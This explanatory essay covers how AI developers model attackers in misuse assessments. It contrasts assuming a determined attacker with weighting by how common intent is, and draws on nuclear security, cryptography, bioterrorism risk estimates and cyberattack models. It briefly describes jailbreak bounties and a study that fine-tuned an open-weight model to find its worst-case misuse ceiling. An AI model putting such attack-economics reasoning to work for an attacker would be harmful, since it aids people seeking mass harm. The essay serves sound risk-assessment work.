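# Assuming a determined attacker or weighting by intent in AI misuse assessments

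## How a misuse assessment describes an attacker

A misuse assessment is an estimate of how much harm people could deliberately do with an AI system. Companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, assess them before release. They concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The result helps them decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

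In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from other dangers of AI by the source of the bad intent, which in misuse is the user. An assessment therefore has to cover both the model, which its developer can test at will, and one or many strangers whom the developer will never meet. The developer must make assumptions about what these strangers know, what they can pay for, what they want, and how long they will keep trying. Security researchers call such a person, group or state a threat actor.

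### From threat model to decision

An assessment starts with a threat model, a concrete account of who does what, how the AI system helps them, and what damage follows. The assessor identifies the abilities the system would need for this to happen and builds tests for them. The developer sets a threshold, the level of ability that counts as dangerous, and commits to a response if the model reaches it. Twelve developers have published frontier safety policies that lay out this chain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research nonprofit, lists capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting deployment in a slightly different set of nine.

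In biology, for example, the threat model describes someone with an ordinary science education who wants to make a known pathogen, lacks the laboratory know-how, and turns to a chatbot for instruction and troubleshooting. A model reaches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers can test for this by running a trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes one from March 2026, in which Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave biosecurity knowledge tasks to two groups of novices. The group with access to several frontier models answered about four times as accurately as the group with only internet search.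 If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI's rule is to hold it back until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Examples of such safeguards in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include classifiers that guard against dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for people who find jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model past its restrictions.

Cyber assessments work the same way. The threat model might be a small criminal group that wants to break into many companies but lacks the staff, so it uses an AI system to find flaws and write attack code. The tests then measure how much of that work the system can do. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, its highest, for an upcoming model called Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to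 Astra* concluded that the model meets that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to put stronger safeguards around the model. At this level, the attacker's own skill hardly matters to the description, which is largely about whether someone wants to use the model against a target.

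What the biology trial tries to capture is uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from using the AI system:

*uplift = chance of success with the system, given an attempt − chance of success without it, given an attempt*

Accuracy on written tasks is only a proxy for success at making a weapon, so the fourfold gap in accuracy does not imply a fourfold increase in danger. Both terms of the subtraction are also conditional on an attempt. A trial of this kind can therefore help estimate conditional risk, the risk of harm if somebody tries, but not how many people would try.

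The tests still rely on assumptions about how persistent an attacker is, and often nobody writes these down. Zhang asks whether "pass@5" or "pass@100" better fits the attacker evaluators have in mind. Under pass@5, a model gets credit for a task if at least one of five tries succeeds; under pass@100, it gets a hundred tries. If a model succeeds on 5% of tries and the tries are independent, the same model passes about 23% of the time for an attacker who makes up to five tries and more than 99% of the time for one who makes up to a hundred.

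Shah and colleagues note that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the company's own testers. To compensate, they give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. This correction is sensible, but its size depends on how much effort one expects from the attacker.

### Capability and intent

Defence analysts were splitting adversaries into two parts long before anyone worried about chatbots. The political scientist J. David Singer, writing in 1958 about how rival states judge each other's armaments, gave the split its best-known form:

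*threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent*

Because the two terms multiply, the threat is zero if either term is zero. A neighbour with a large army and no wish to attack is no threat, and neither is a bitter enemy without weapons. Singer meant the formula to describe how governments see one another, and the second term, intent, has no natural units. Analysts can count divisions and missiles, but they have to infer intentions from signals, psychology and past conduct, which partly explains why capability gets the more careful treatment.

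The governments Singer described were also watching a known rival, whereas the developer of a public AI system faces everyone who might open an account. Capability then becomes the range of skill across that population, and intent becomes partly the number of people at a given level of skill who would attempt misuse at all.

SP 800-30, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to risk assessment, last revised in 2012, applies the split to computer security and adds to it. The assessor rates an adversary on three scales, each running from very low to very high, which keeps judgements about skill separate from judgements about motive. The capability scale covers expertise, resources and opportunity. The intent scale covers how serious a harm the adversary is after and how much it cares about detection. The targeting scale covers how persistently it pursues one particular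 organisation. The assessor uses these ratings to judge how likely the adversary is to start an attack, and then separately judges how likely an attack, once under way, is to do damage.

In AI misuse, an attacker's skill tier, intent and determination are distinct. A skill tier is a class of threat actors with similar expertise and resources, such as novices with a basic technical background. Intent is the aim of causing a given kind of harm, as distinct from the ability to cause it. Determination is how much time, money, failure and personal risk an actor with intent will accept before giving up. An actor's determination may not match their intent. Someone who sincerely wants to bring down a hospital's network may lose interest after a wasted weekend, while a hired intruder with no grudge against anybody may keep going for a year because the pay is good.

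### What twelve developers wrote

Zhang went through the frontier safety policies of twelve developers as they stood on April 21, 2026, and copied out every phrase that describes a threat actor in connection with weapons or cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no such actor. The wording of the other eight looks like this:

| Developer | Less skilled actors | More capable actors | Word for motive or persistence |
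|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert"; "a moderately skilled actor" | none | none |
| Anthropic | "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | none |
| G42 | "individual with only introductory biology experience" | none | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" | none |
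| Magic | "non-expert malicious actor" | "malicious expert actor" | "malicious" |
| Meta | "low and moderate skill actors" | "A well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | none |
| Microsoft | "low-skilled actor" | "an existing expert (PhD level education in related fields)" | none |
| OpenAI | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "an expert"; "professional hackers" | "terrorists" |

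Zhang mostly criticizes the descriptions for being vague about what makes someone an expert and how much money counts as "well-resourced". Zhang does not count how many developers omit motivation, but the quotations show that nine of the twelve do. Four describe no actor, and five of the other eight describe one only by skill and resources.

Meta's policy refers to "incentivized adversaries". In METR's excerpts, Amazon refers to "malicious actors" and Microsoft to an actor "seeking to develop and deploy" a weapon. Each phrase gives the actor an aim, as any attack scenario must, but none indicates how common that aim is within a tier or at what point the actor stops. Only G42 uses the word "determined", and it doesn't define the term in hours or dollars. Magic comes closest to measuring effort, describing an attacker at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three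 months and $1 million on computing.

Google DeepMind's biological threshold is defined in terms of uplift that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so strictly, judging whether a model has reached this threshold requires some estimate of how often people try. The policy wording that METR reproduces contains no such estimate. Regulators have not pressed for one either. In the passage METR quotes, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and only permits them to add risk estimates.

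### Six capacities and no motive

Zhang proposes a taxonomy to replace labels such as "moderately capable". It has six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers, for a total of 29 tiers. Technical sophistication ranges from typing prompts into an existing interface to redefining what AI can do. Prior domain knowledge covers what the actor already understands about fields such as virology or network intrusion. Organisational capacity ranges from a lone individual to an institution with more than a hundred members, and operational infrastructure ranges from public resources to large dedicated facilities. Financial capacity ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time horizon from under 24 hours to over six months.

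Some of these tiers are based on records of real attacks. For the money tiers, Zhang draws on a Norwegian study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. At the other extreme, the sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, cost about $69 million.

Motive is not one of the six attributes, because Zhang chose them to capture "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries", and motive is not a capacity. One example profile, the "radicalized graduate researcher", is trained in microbiology, works alone, and has access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000 to spend. Zhang's text calls this person ideologically committed, but none of the six tier codes that are supposed to define the profile records that commitment. Without the title and commentary,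 the first five codes would fit many graduate students who have never wished anyone harm.

The sixth code, time horizon, differs from the others because it makes sense only for someone who already has intent. Zhang defines it as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparation. It also partly captures determination, because a patient actor can wait for better conditions and recover from failed attempts. Zhang gives the graduate researcher a horizon of one to six months and the other example, a criminal group of five, one day to one week. The group's horizon is shorter because it wants quick profit, so motive determines the value of this attribute even though motive is not itself an attribute.

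Time horizon is only a partial proxy for determination because it leaves out willingness to risk prison or spend one's last savings. (Financial capacity measures what an actor could spend, not what they would.) The data behind it also come from people who went ahead. For physical attacks, Zhang uses 272 cases from the American Terrorism Study with usable dates. A quarter of them took 20 days or less to plan, and a quarter took 286 days or more. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spent inside a network before detection, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang treats both as rough proxies. People who considered an attack and dropped the idea are unlikely to appear in either dataset, so the figures don't show how quickly a typical person with intent gives up.

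### Revisions since April 2026

Several policies have changed since Zhang's cut-off. Anthropic issued new versions on April 29, May 26 and July 8, but kept the same description of the novice. For novel weapons, the current text refers to a "well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top international programs. Anthropic adds there that it means the sorts of teams that real-world threat actors could realistically have. This answers Zhang's complaint about vague labels fairly well, but it doesn't address motive or how often such teams would try. Anthropic does refer to probability when it recommends that developers show users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe.

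Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm. However, the risk tiers in that document still describe what a model could do for novices, experts or "small organizations", and don't include how often these actors would attempt harm. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that five large developers have fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack any quantitative thresholds.

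An assessor who leaves intent unspecified still makes an assumption about it, which affects the decision. Setting a threshold at "could help a novice build a weapon", for example, amounts to assuming that some novice wants to build one. The assessor can make this assumption explicit by supposing that every skill tier includes a persistent attacker who wants to cause the most serious harm. Alternatively, the assessor can estimate how many people in each tier would attempt the harm in a given year and how hard they would try.

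## What it means to assume a fully determined attacker

Worst-case motivation is the assumption that a skill tier contains at least one attacker who wants the most serious harm and does not give up. It combines several assumptions about what a person wants and what they will put up with.

In *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, a conference talk from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Wyss (2022) lists what an analyst has to judge before putting a probability on an attack. Some person or group has to exist during the period in question. They have to decide that an attack would get them something they want and that the risk of failure, the costs and the sacrifices are acceptable. They also have to prefer this opportunity to every other one they know of. Two further items, finding a weakness and obtaining the tools and skills to exploit it, concern capability. An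 analyst who assumes worst-case motivation treats all the other conditions as met and judges only these two.

For AI misuse, this comes to five suppositions:

| Supposition | What the assessor takes for granted | Someone it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tries | At least one person in the tier makes an attempt | A trained microbiologist with no wish to hurt anyone |
| Gravest aim | The attacker wants the worst harm the scenario allows | A ransomware group that needs its victim to recover and pay |
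| Persistence | Failure, boredom and expense do not end the attempt | A student who drops the plan after one failed experiment |
| Personal sacrifice | Prison or death is an acceptable price | An intruder who logs off at the first sign of being watched |
| Best route | The attacker finds and takes the most effective option | An extremist attached to one weapon for its symbolism |

An assessor can accept some of these assumptions and reject others. An assessor can reasonably assume that criminals will try to break into a bank, keep at it for months, and look for the weakest point, but it would be odd to assume that they want to destroy the banking system or are willing to die. Other attackers are willing to die but abandon anything that takes more than a week to prepare.

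The assumption that an attacker always picks the most effective option is unusual because it can make a model look less dangerous. Such an attacker will use a rival model, a textbook or a hired expert if that works better, so an assessor who takes the assumption seriously has to compare the model with the attacker's best alternative.

### Setting the probability of attack to one

Engineers who protect buildings and power plants write risk as a product of three terms. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, another paper from Sandia, give it in this form:

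*risk = P(attack) × (1 − P(defence works)) × consequence*

P(attack) is the probability that someone attacks, P(defence works) is the probability that the security system stops them, and the consequence is the loss if it doesn't.

Assuming worst-case motivation affects all three terms. Assuming that somebody tries sets P(attack) to 1, and assuming they have the most harmful aim puts the consequence at the top of its range. An attacker who persists, accepts personal sacrifice and takes the best route also lowers P(defence works). For example, guards who would scare off a burglar may not stop someone who is prepared to die.

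Biringer and Danneels assume that an attacker would take the best route. Their analyst maps the paths an intruder could take and rates the whole system by its least protected path. But they don't assume that anyone will attack. The analyst rates that likelihood separately, by asking whether a threat is present, what it can do, whether it has shown intent to attack, what it has done before, and whether it is preparing to attack this particular target.

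With P(attack) set to 1, the first term drops out and leaves the conditional risk:

*conditional risk = (1 − P(defence works)) × consequence*

Suppose a company worries about fraud and sabotage. The chance of a fraud attempt in a given year is 50%, the defences stop 90% of attempts, and a success costs $10 million. The chance of a sabotage attempt is 0.1%, the defences stop half of attempts, and a success costs $1 billion. Each threat then has an expected cost of $500,000 a year. If the company sets P(attack) to 1, the expected cost rises to $1 million for fraud and $500 million for sabotage. These figures are sound estimates of the loss if somebody tries, but they are misleading as a forecast or as a basis for dividing a budget between the two threats.

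If two locks cost the same and face the same saboteur, the one that stops more attempts is the better buy whatever P(attack) is. But most security decisions also involve cost. Durán, Wyss and colleagues note in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* that the usual measure of physical security, the probability that the system works against a fixed attacker, performs poorly in cost-benefit analysis. The measure remains popular. In August 2025, Sandia National Laboratories proposed a way of quantifying security risk at US nuclear plants that centres on this probability.

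Even setting P(attack) to 1 can underestimate the expected harm, because there may be more than one attack. If 200 groups each make one attempt in a year, and each has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is ten. A calculation for one determined attacker gives 0.05. For common crimes such as online fraud, an assessor who assumes a single relentless criminal may therefore miss most of the harm.

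Wyss objects to the formula mainly because its terms depend on one another. Better defences lower the probability of attack, because some people give up and others choose a different target. If the assessor has fixed P(attack) at 1, neither effect can show up in the result. An AI developer that bans abusive accounts and reports dangerous users to the police may well discourage others from trying, but an assessment of conditional risk leaves out this deterrent effect.

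### What a skilled attacker could do

Worst-case capability is a separate assumption about the most an attacker could achieve with a system. OpenAI made this assumption in 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find the "ceiling" for misuse in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with other models.

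Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which is far more than most people have. They acknowledge that some of their preparation probably took more expertise than a novice has, and say that this helps them estimate an upper bound on the danger from novices. They still limit the attacker's capability by assuming that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

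The altered model scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and no higher than o3 on any of its cybersecurity tests. The o3 model was itself below OpenAI's High threshold. In biology, the altered model was generally the most capable open-weight model, though often by a small margin. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even this version did not reach High in either field.

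The study does not estimate how many people would go to this trouble, and Wallace and colleagues do not present it as a final judgement of the risk. The omission matters fairly little given the result, because if a well-funded expert gains little from the model, the total harm can be large only if there are a great many attackers. A worrying result would have been much harder to act on, because OpenAI would have known that a team with a million dollars could make gpt-oss dangerous, but not whether any such team wanted to or would have preferred a rival's model.

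One cybersecurity result shows why persistence and personal sacrifice need separate treatment. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to reach a 75% success rate on a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries in private, for example when searching published code for flaws. On a live system, each failed try could alert the defenders, so they expect that needing so many tries would deter anyone who wants to stay hidden. An attacker who doesn't mind being caught would mainly worry that the defenders would shut them out before they succeeded.

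### The attackers a nuclear plant must defeat

US rules for nuclear plants have included a determined attacker since 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant's security must be able to stop. In explaining the rule, the NRC states that plants must defend against these attackers "with high assurance". The term "design basis threat" resembles one from safety engineering, where designers choose an earthquake or a flood that the plant must withstand.

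The current version of *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, published in the government's online eCFR, describes a "determined violent external assault" by dedicated people who are "willing to kill or be killed". They want to sabotage the plant or steal nuclear material. They have military training and know which equipment to target. They may also have help from an insider, who might disable alarms or join in the fighting. They can come through one entrance or several at once, so the plant cannot assume they will choose a poor way in.

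The regulation places almost no limit on how far the attackers will go, but it tightly restricts their means. The attackers have hand-held automatic weapons, explosives and other equipment they can carry, land and water vehicles, and bombs delivered by truck or boat. They may also mount a cyberattack. They do not come by air, an omission that World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* pointed out when the NRC revised the rule.

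For decades, US regulators had nuclear plants prepare for an attack while supposing that the attackers would want to survive it. In the 1990s, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the design basis threat was a team of three, with one insider who supplied information but stayed out of the assault. This had changed little since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists would not die for their cause. The final rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), kept the requirement to prepare for an attack but added the words about being willing to kill or be killed, to cover suicide attacks.

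Fixing the attacker's motivation has a practical use here, because a plant's guards need a definite opponent to plan and train against, and the operator can't work out how many guards to hire from a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an assault. But planners still consider evidence about intent before they settle on a description of the attacker. The NRC regularly reviews the threat and revises the description as circumstances change. For critical infrastructure in general, Biringer and Danneels have the analyst interview police and intelligence agencies first. Their example is an environmental group that has only ever demonstrated at a site and then announces plans for sabotage.

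The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends the same order to governments. The state first assesses the threats it faces, including what motivates potential attackers and whether they would risk their lives, and then uses this assessment to write a design basis threat for plant operators. The nuclear precedent therefore supports having the people who design the defences assume a fixed level of motivation, but it gives little support to an assessor ignoring evidence about intent altogether.

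### The adversary in cryptography

Cryptographers go further and leave motive out of their definitions. Their adversary is an idealised opponent who tries to defeat the purpose of a system, usually by reading or altering protected messages. They treat the attack as a game and score the adversary by its advantage:

*advantage = chance of breaking the system − chance of succeeding by guessing*

An adversary who guesses at random which of two messages someone has encrypted will be right half the time. One who is right 50.1% of the time has an advantage of 0.001. Cryptographers call a system secure if no adversary within stated limits can get more than a negligible advantage.

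Since this definition covers every possible adversary within the limits, nobody has to find out which ones exist. Cryptographers can use such a demanding standard because a longer key adds very little work for users and makes guessing almost hopeless. If the only way into a system is to guess a 128-bit key, an attacker who makes a billion billion guesses a second for a whole year has about a one in ten trillion chance of finding it. At those odds, the attacker's hatred of the victim or fear of prison makes no practical difference, and a thousand more such attackers would make very little.

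The usual limits concern capability. Most definitions restrict the adversary's computing time, although some allow an unlimited amount. They also specify the adversary's access, such as whether it can only listen or can also alter messages in transit. Cryptographers occasionally relax the assumption about motivation too. In 2010 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied "covert" adversaries, who are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught. A protocol can be secure enough against such an opponent if it exposes cheating with a reasonable probability, which allows more efficient protocols. Of the five suppositions, Aumann and Lindell dropped only the one about personal sacrifice.

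AI safeguards offer much weaker guarantees than a good cipher. No developer can show that a persistent user has only a one in ten trillion chance of talking a chatbot past its restrictions. When the chance of success is a few per cent, the amount of harm depends heavily on how many people try.

### How much attack a product must withstand

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. A laboratory tries to break the product, and the standard uses "attack potential", a measure of what an attack demands of the attacker, to determine when the laboratory can stop. Under the evaluation method, Common Criteria (2022), the laboratory records how much time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attack would take.

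At the second-highest of five levels of testing, the product has to resist an attacker with Moderate attack potential. Evaluators don't have to look for weaknesses that would take more than that to exploit. If they find one anyway, they report it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. At the highest level, they assume an attacker with High attack potential. Evaluators can also account for persistence without running every attempt, by calculating the outcome if a first test shows that repeated tries would probably succeed after a certain number.

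Motivation is not among the five factors. The previous edition of the method, version 3.1, counts motivation as part of attack potential but cautions that it rarely indicates the probability of an attack unless it is extremely high or absent. Motivation may also indicate how valuable the target is, and how much expertise and money an attacker is willing to commit. An evaluator therefore treats a highly motivated attacker as a better-equipped one. Judging whether an attack is likely is mainly up to the company that makes the product, when it decides whether to pay for an evaluation and how demanding it should be.

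This approach suits a laboratory, which can measure how hard an attack is but cannot survey criminals. It also requires the laboratory to state on the certificate the most effort it assumes an attacker will make.

### A novice who studies for three years

If strong motivation leads people to acquire expertise, determination becomes harder to separate from skill. Someone who wants to make a pathogen but knows only school biology might be determined enough to study for three years. It is unclear whether that person would still be a novice.

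Zhang's taxonomy rates prior knowledge and time horizon separately, so this person starts in the lowest knowledge tier with the longest time horizon. But Zhang points out that a longer horizon also lets an actor accumulate knowledge, so after three years the original tier is out of date.

How much expertise the person has gained depends on what they did in those years. Zhang borrows three categories from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes. A novice has only a general education. A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge of a specific discipline but no practical experience of developing weapons, and an expert has both. Three years with books and a chatbot might produce a sub-expert but would be much less likely to produce an expert, because much laboratory skill comes only with practice.

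Such people are probably rare. In the terrorism data that Zhang uses, 98% of planning cycles ended within three years, so only about five of the 272 lasted longer. But the data cover only the planning of an attack, so they could miss someone who studied first and formed the plan later.

The label affects how an assessor measures uplift. If the assessor classifies people by what they know at the end, our student counts as a sub-expert, and whatever the AI system taught them is left out of the estimate for novices. This would hide one of the main ways a chatbot could help. It makes more sense to classify people by what they know at the start and count any teaching by the system as uplift.

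But then the assessor also needs a deadline. Suppose that a novice working without AI has a 1% chance of succeeding in any given month, and that an AI system raises this to 3%:

| Time before giving up | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| 3 years | 30% | 67% | 36 points |
| 20 years | 91% | 99.9% | 9 points |

Uplift rises at first and then falls. If the attacker never gives up, the chances of success with and without the system both approach 100%, so the uplift approaches zero. This assumes a constant monthly chance of success, which is a simplification. Some people would never succeed alone, and for them the uplift stays large however long they try. Still, the assessor cannot measure how much an AI system helps a determined attacker without deciding how long the attacker has.

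"Does not give up" therefore has to mean "does not give up before a stated amount of time and money runs out". Anthropic's assumption that attackers work for months sets such a limit on time. With a three-year limit, the student is a novice with three years to spend. With a six-month limit, the assessment covers only the student's first six months of work, and the assessor has to use a higher skill tier to cover the person the student later becomes.

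## What it means to weight attackers by how common the intent is

An intent-conditioned profile describes a threat actor and adds an estimate of how many such actors would attempt a given harm and how hard they would try. Zhang's profile of a radicalized graduate researcher lists the person's training, money and laboratory access. An intent-conditioned version might add that three in ten million people with this training try to make an epidemic virus in a given year, and that a third of those who put in a month of work are still working on it after three months.

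With such estimates for every skill tier, an assessor can calculate how much harm an AI system would add in a year:

*expected extra harm = sum over tiers of (N × q × a × Δp × h)*

| Term | Meaning | Where an estimate can come from |
|---|---|---|
| N | People in the tier | Education and income statistics |
| q | Intent prevalence, the share who would attempt the harm in a year | Past attacks, comparable crimes, expert judgement |
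| a | Attempts per attacker in a year | Crime records, expert judgement |
| Δp | Uplift, the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds | Capability tests, trials with human participants |
| h | Harm per success | Past attacks, accidents, natural disasters |

Suppose a tier contains 10 million people, and one in a million of them tries to sabotage a factory's computers in a given year. Each makes two attempts, an AI system raises each attempt's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and each success costs $3 million. Ten people then make 20 attempts, the system adds one success on average, and the expected extra harm from this tier is $3 million a year. The assessor does the same for the other tiers and adds up the results.

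The product N × q × a is the number of attempts per year. An assessor who assumes worst-case motivation sets that number to one and takes h from the top of its range, leaving only Δp to investigate.

Capability tests mainly help estimate Δp. They can also change the estimate of h, for example by showing that a model can design a deadlier pathogen. A test may show that a system speeds up an attack, which makes more attempts possible, but it doesn't measure a or q.

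### What the weighting can refer to

Weighting attackers by intent can mean estimating whether anyone tries, what harm they choose, or how long they persist. The claim that hardly any biologists are murderers is about whether anyone tries, the claim that terrorists prefer bombs to viruses is about the choice of harm, and the claim that most amateurs would give up after a failed experiment is about persistence. All three lower the estimated risk, but each affects a different term in the formula.

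An assessor has to name a harm before giving a value to q, the term for whether anyone tries. Far more people would commit fraud than murder, and far more would commit murder than start an epidemic. Running the formula separately for each harm, with its own q and h, is therefore safer. An assessor who combines a q for all hackers with an h from the worst cyberattack on record assumes that even petty thieves intend that much damage.

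Persistence affects both *a* and Δp. An attacker who tries again after a failure raises *a*, and one who works longer on a single attempt changes Δp, because uplift depends on how much time the attacker has.

An assessor can weight one of these and still assume the worst about the others. For instance, a bank might estimate how many criminals will attack it in a year but assume that each will keep trying for as long as it takes.

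### How many people would try to start an epidemic

The most detailed attempt to assign values to these terms for biology is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research nonprofit GovAI. It estimates the risk that an individual or a group of up to five makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

His model multiplies six numbers. The first is the number of people in each tier who could afford a home laboratory, which costs roughly $10,000 to $100,000. He then estimates the share who could make an influenza virus under good laboratory conditions, and the share of those who could also obtain the DNA, avoid the police and release the virus. The fourth number, which he calls the radicalization rate, is the share who would put at least a month of work into such a plan in a given year. It combines q and a, since each attacker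 counts once a year. The last two numbers are the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, about 20%, and the deaths if it does, about 2.5 million. Their product is h, about 500,000 expected deaths per release.

These are his central estimates for the terms that differ between tiers, with and without an AI system that coaches people in laboratory work and planning:

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
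|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Hardly anyone is known to have tried to start an epidemic, so Righetti compares four indirect estimates of the radicalization rate. A database of terrorist attempts to obtain unconventional weapons has 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About two historical cases seem to involve science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which suggests roughly 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Americans have tried to assassinate their president at a rate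 of about 0.1 per million, and he guesses that attempts at epidemic terrorism worldwide may be about as frequent. He also multiplies the number of people who hold certain extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent, which gives 0.00002 to 0.01 per million. He treats this as a minimum. Finally, he surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Their estimates for PhDs ranged from 1 to 100 per million, which he treats as a maximum because some respondents may have misread the question.

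He settles on 0.3 per million for PhDs, with a 90% range of 0.03 to 3, and on 0.03 per million for science and engineering graduates, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. The rate for PhDs is higher because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed.

Applied to whole tiers, the central rates imply about one attempt by a PhD every 22 years, three by other science and engineering graduates every five years, and two by everyone else every year. PhDs would make fewer than 2% of the attempts but account for about three quarters of the risk, because so few people in the other tiers could succeed.

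Without AI help, Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year and the expected deaths at 2,000 a year, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. The radicalization rate multiplies everything else, so moving it from the bottom to the top of its range in every tier would raise the result a hundredfold. If only the rate for science and engineering graduates rose, to one per million (more than 30 times his central estimate), expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. If instead 10% of these graduates could make the virus but no more of them wanted to, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000 a year.

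Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to his, but they had read his reasoning first, which may have moved their estimates towards his. The median superforecaster's range for science and engineering graduates was about three times higher than his.

### People who try because the system exists

In Righetti's model, the AI coach raises the number of people who could carry out an attack about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable are in tiers where the intent is rarer. An estimate based only on how many people gain the ability would overstate the increase in risk.

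Even the sevenfold increase depends partly on an assumption about intent. Righetti doubles the radicalization rate for everyone except PhDs, on the grounds that people who know an AI system improves their odds may be more willing to try. The simple formula leaves this out because it keeps q fixed. If q rises from q₀ to q₁ while the chance of success rises from p₀ to p₁, the extra harm from a tier is:

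*extra harm = N × a × h × [q₀ × Δp + (q₁ − q₀) × p₁]*

The term q₀ × Δp covers people who would have tried anyway, and (q₁ − q₀) × p₁ covers people who try only because the system exists. Every success in the second group counts as extra harm, even if the person could have succeeded without help.

Multiplying the central values gives an annual chance of about 1.1% if intent doubles and 0.7% if it doesn't, compared with 0.16% without an AI system. Nearly half of the added risk therefore comes from the assumed increase in intent. That assumption is Righetti's own judgement, and a trial of how well novices perform in a laboratory can't test it.

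In a further scenario, the AI system also helps to find a more dangerous virus. The number of attackers stays the same as with the coach alone, and the rise in expected deaths to 52,000 a year comes entirely from h.

### Which harm cyberattackers pursue

Righetti studies a single harm, epidemics, so his radicalization rate already reflects how many attackers would choose that harm. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. But someone acting alone may have fewer allies whom an epidemic could harm, and a few ideologies welcome mass death. The rate could be low for epidemics and much higher for poisonings or bombings, which an AI system might also make easier.

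Cyberattackers pursue a wider range of aims, and there are enough of them to count. In a study led by the organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore replace N and q with a direct estimate of the number of active attackers:

*expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

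Each of the nine scenarios has its own model. Attackers range from hobbyists (level 1) to the most capable state agencies (level 5).

| Attacker level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, meaning deceptive messages, and email fraud | Businesses with money or valuable data |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Businesses with money or valuable data |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Businesses with money or valuable data |
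| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Businesses with money or valuable data |
| 3 | Ransomware | Small companies |
| 3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| 4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure facilities |
| 4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure facilities |
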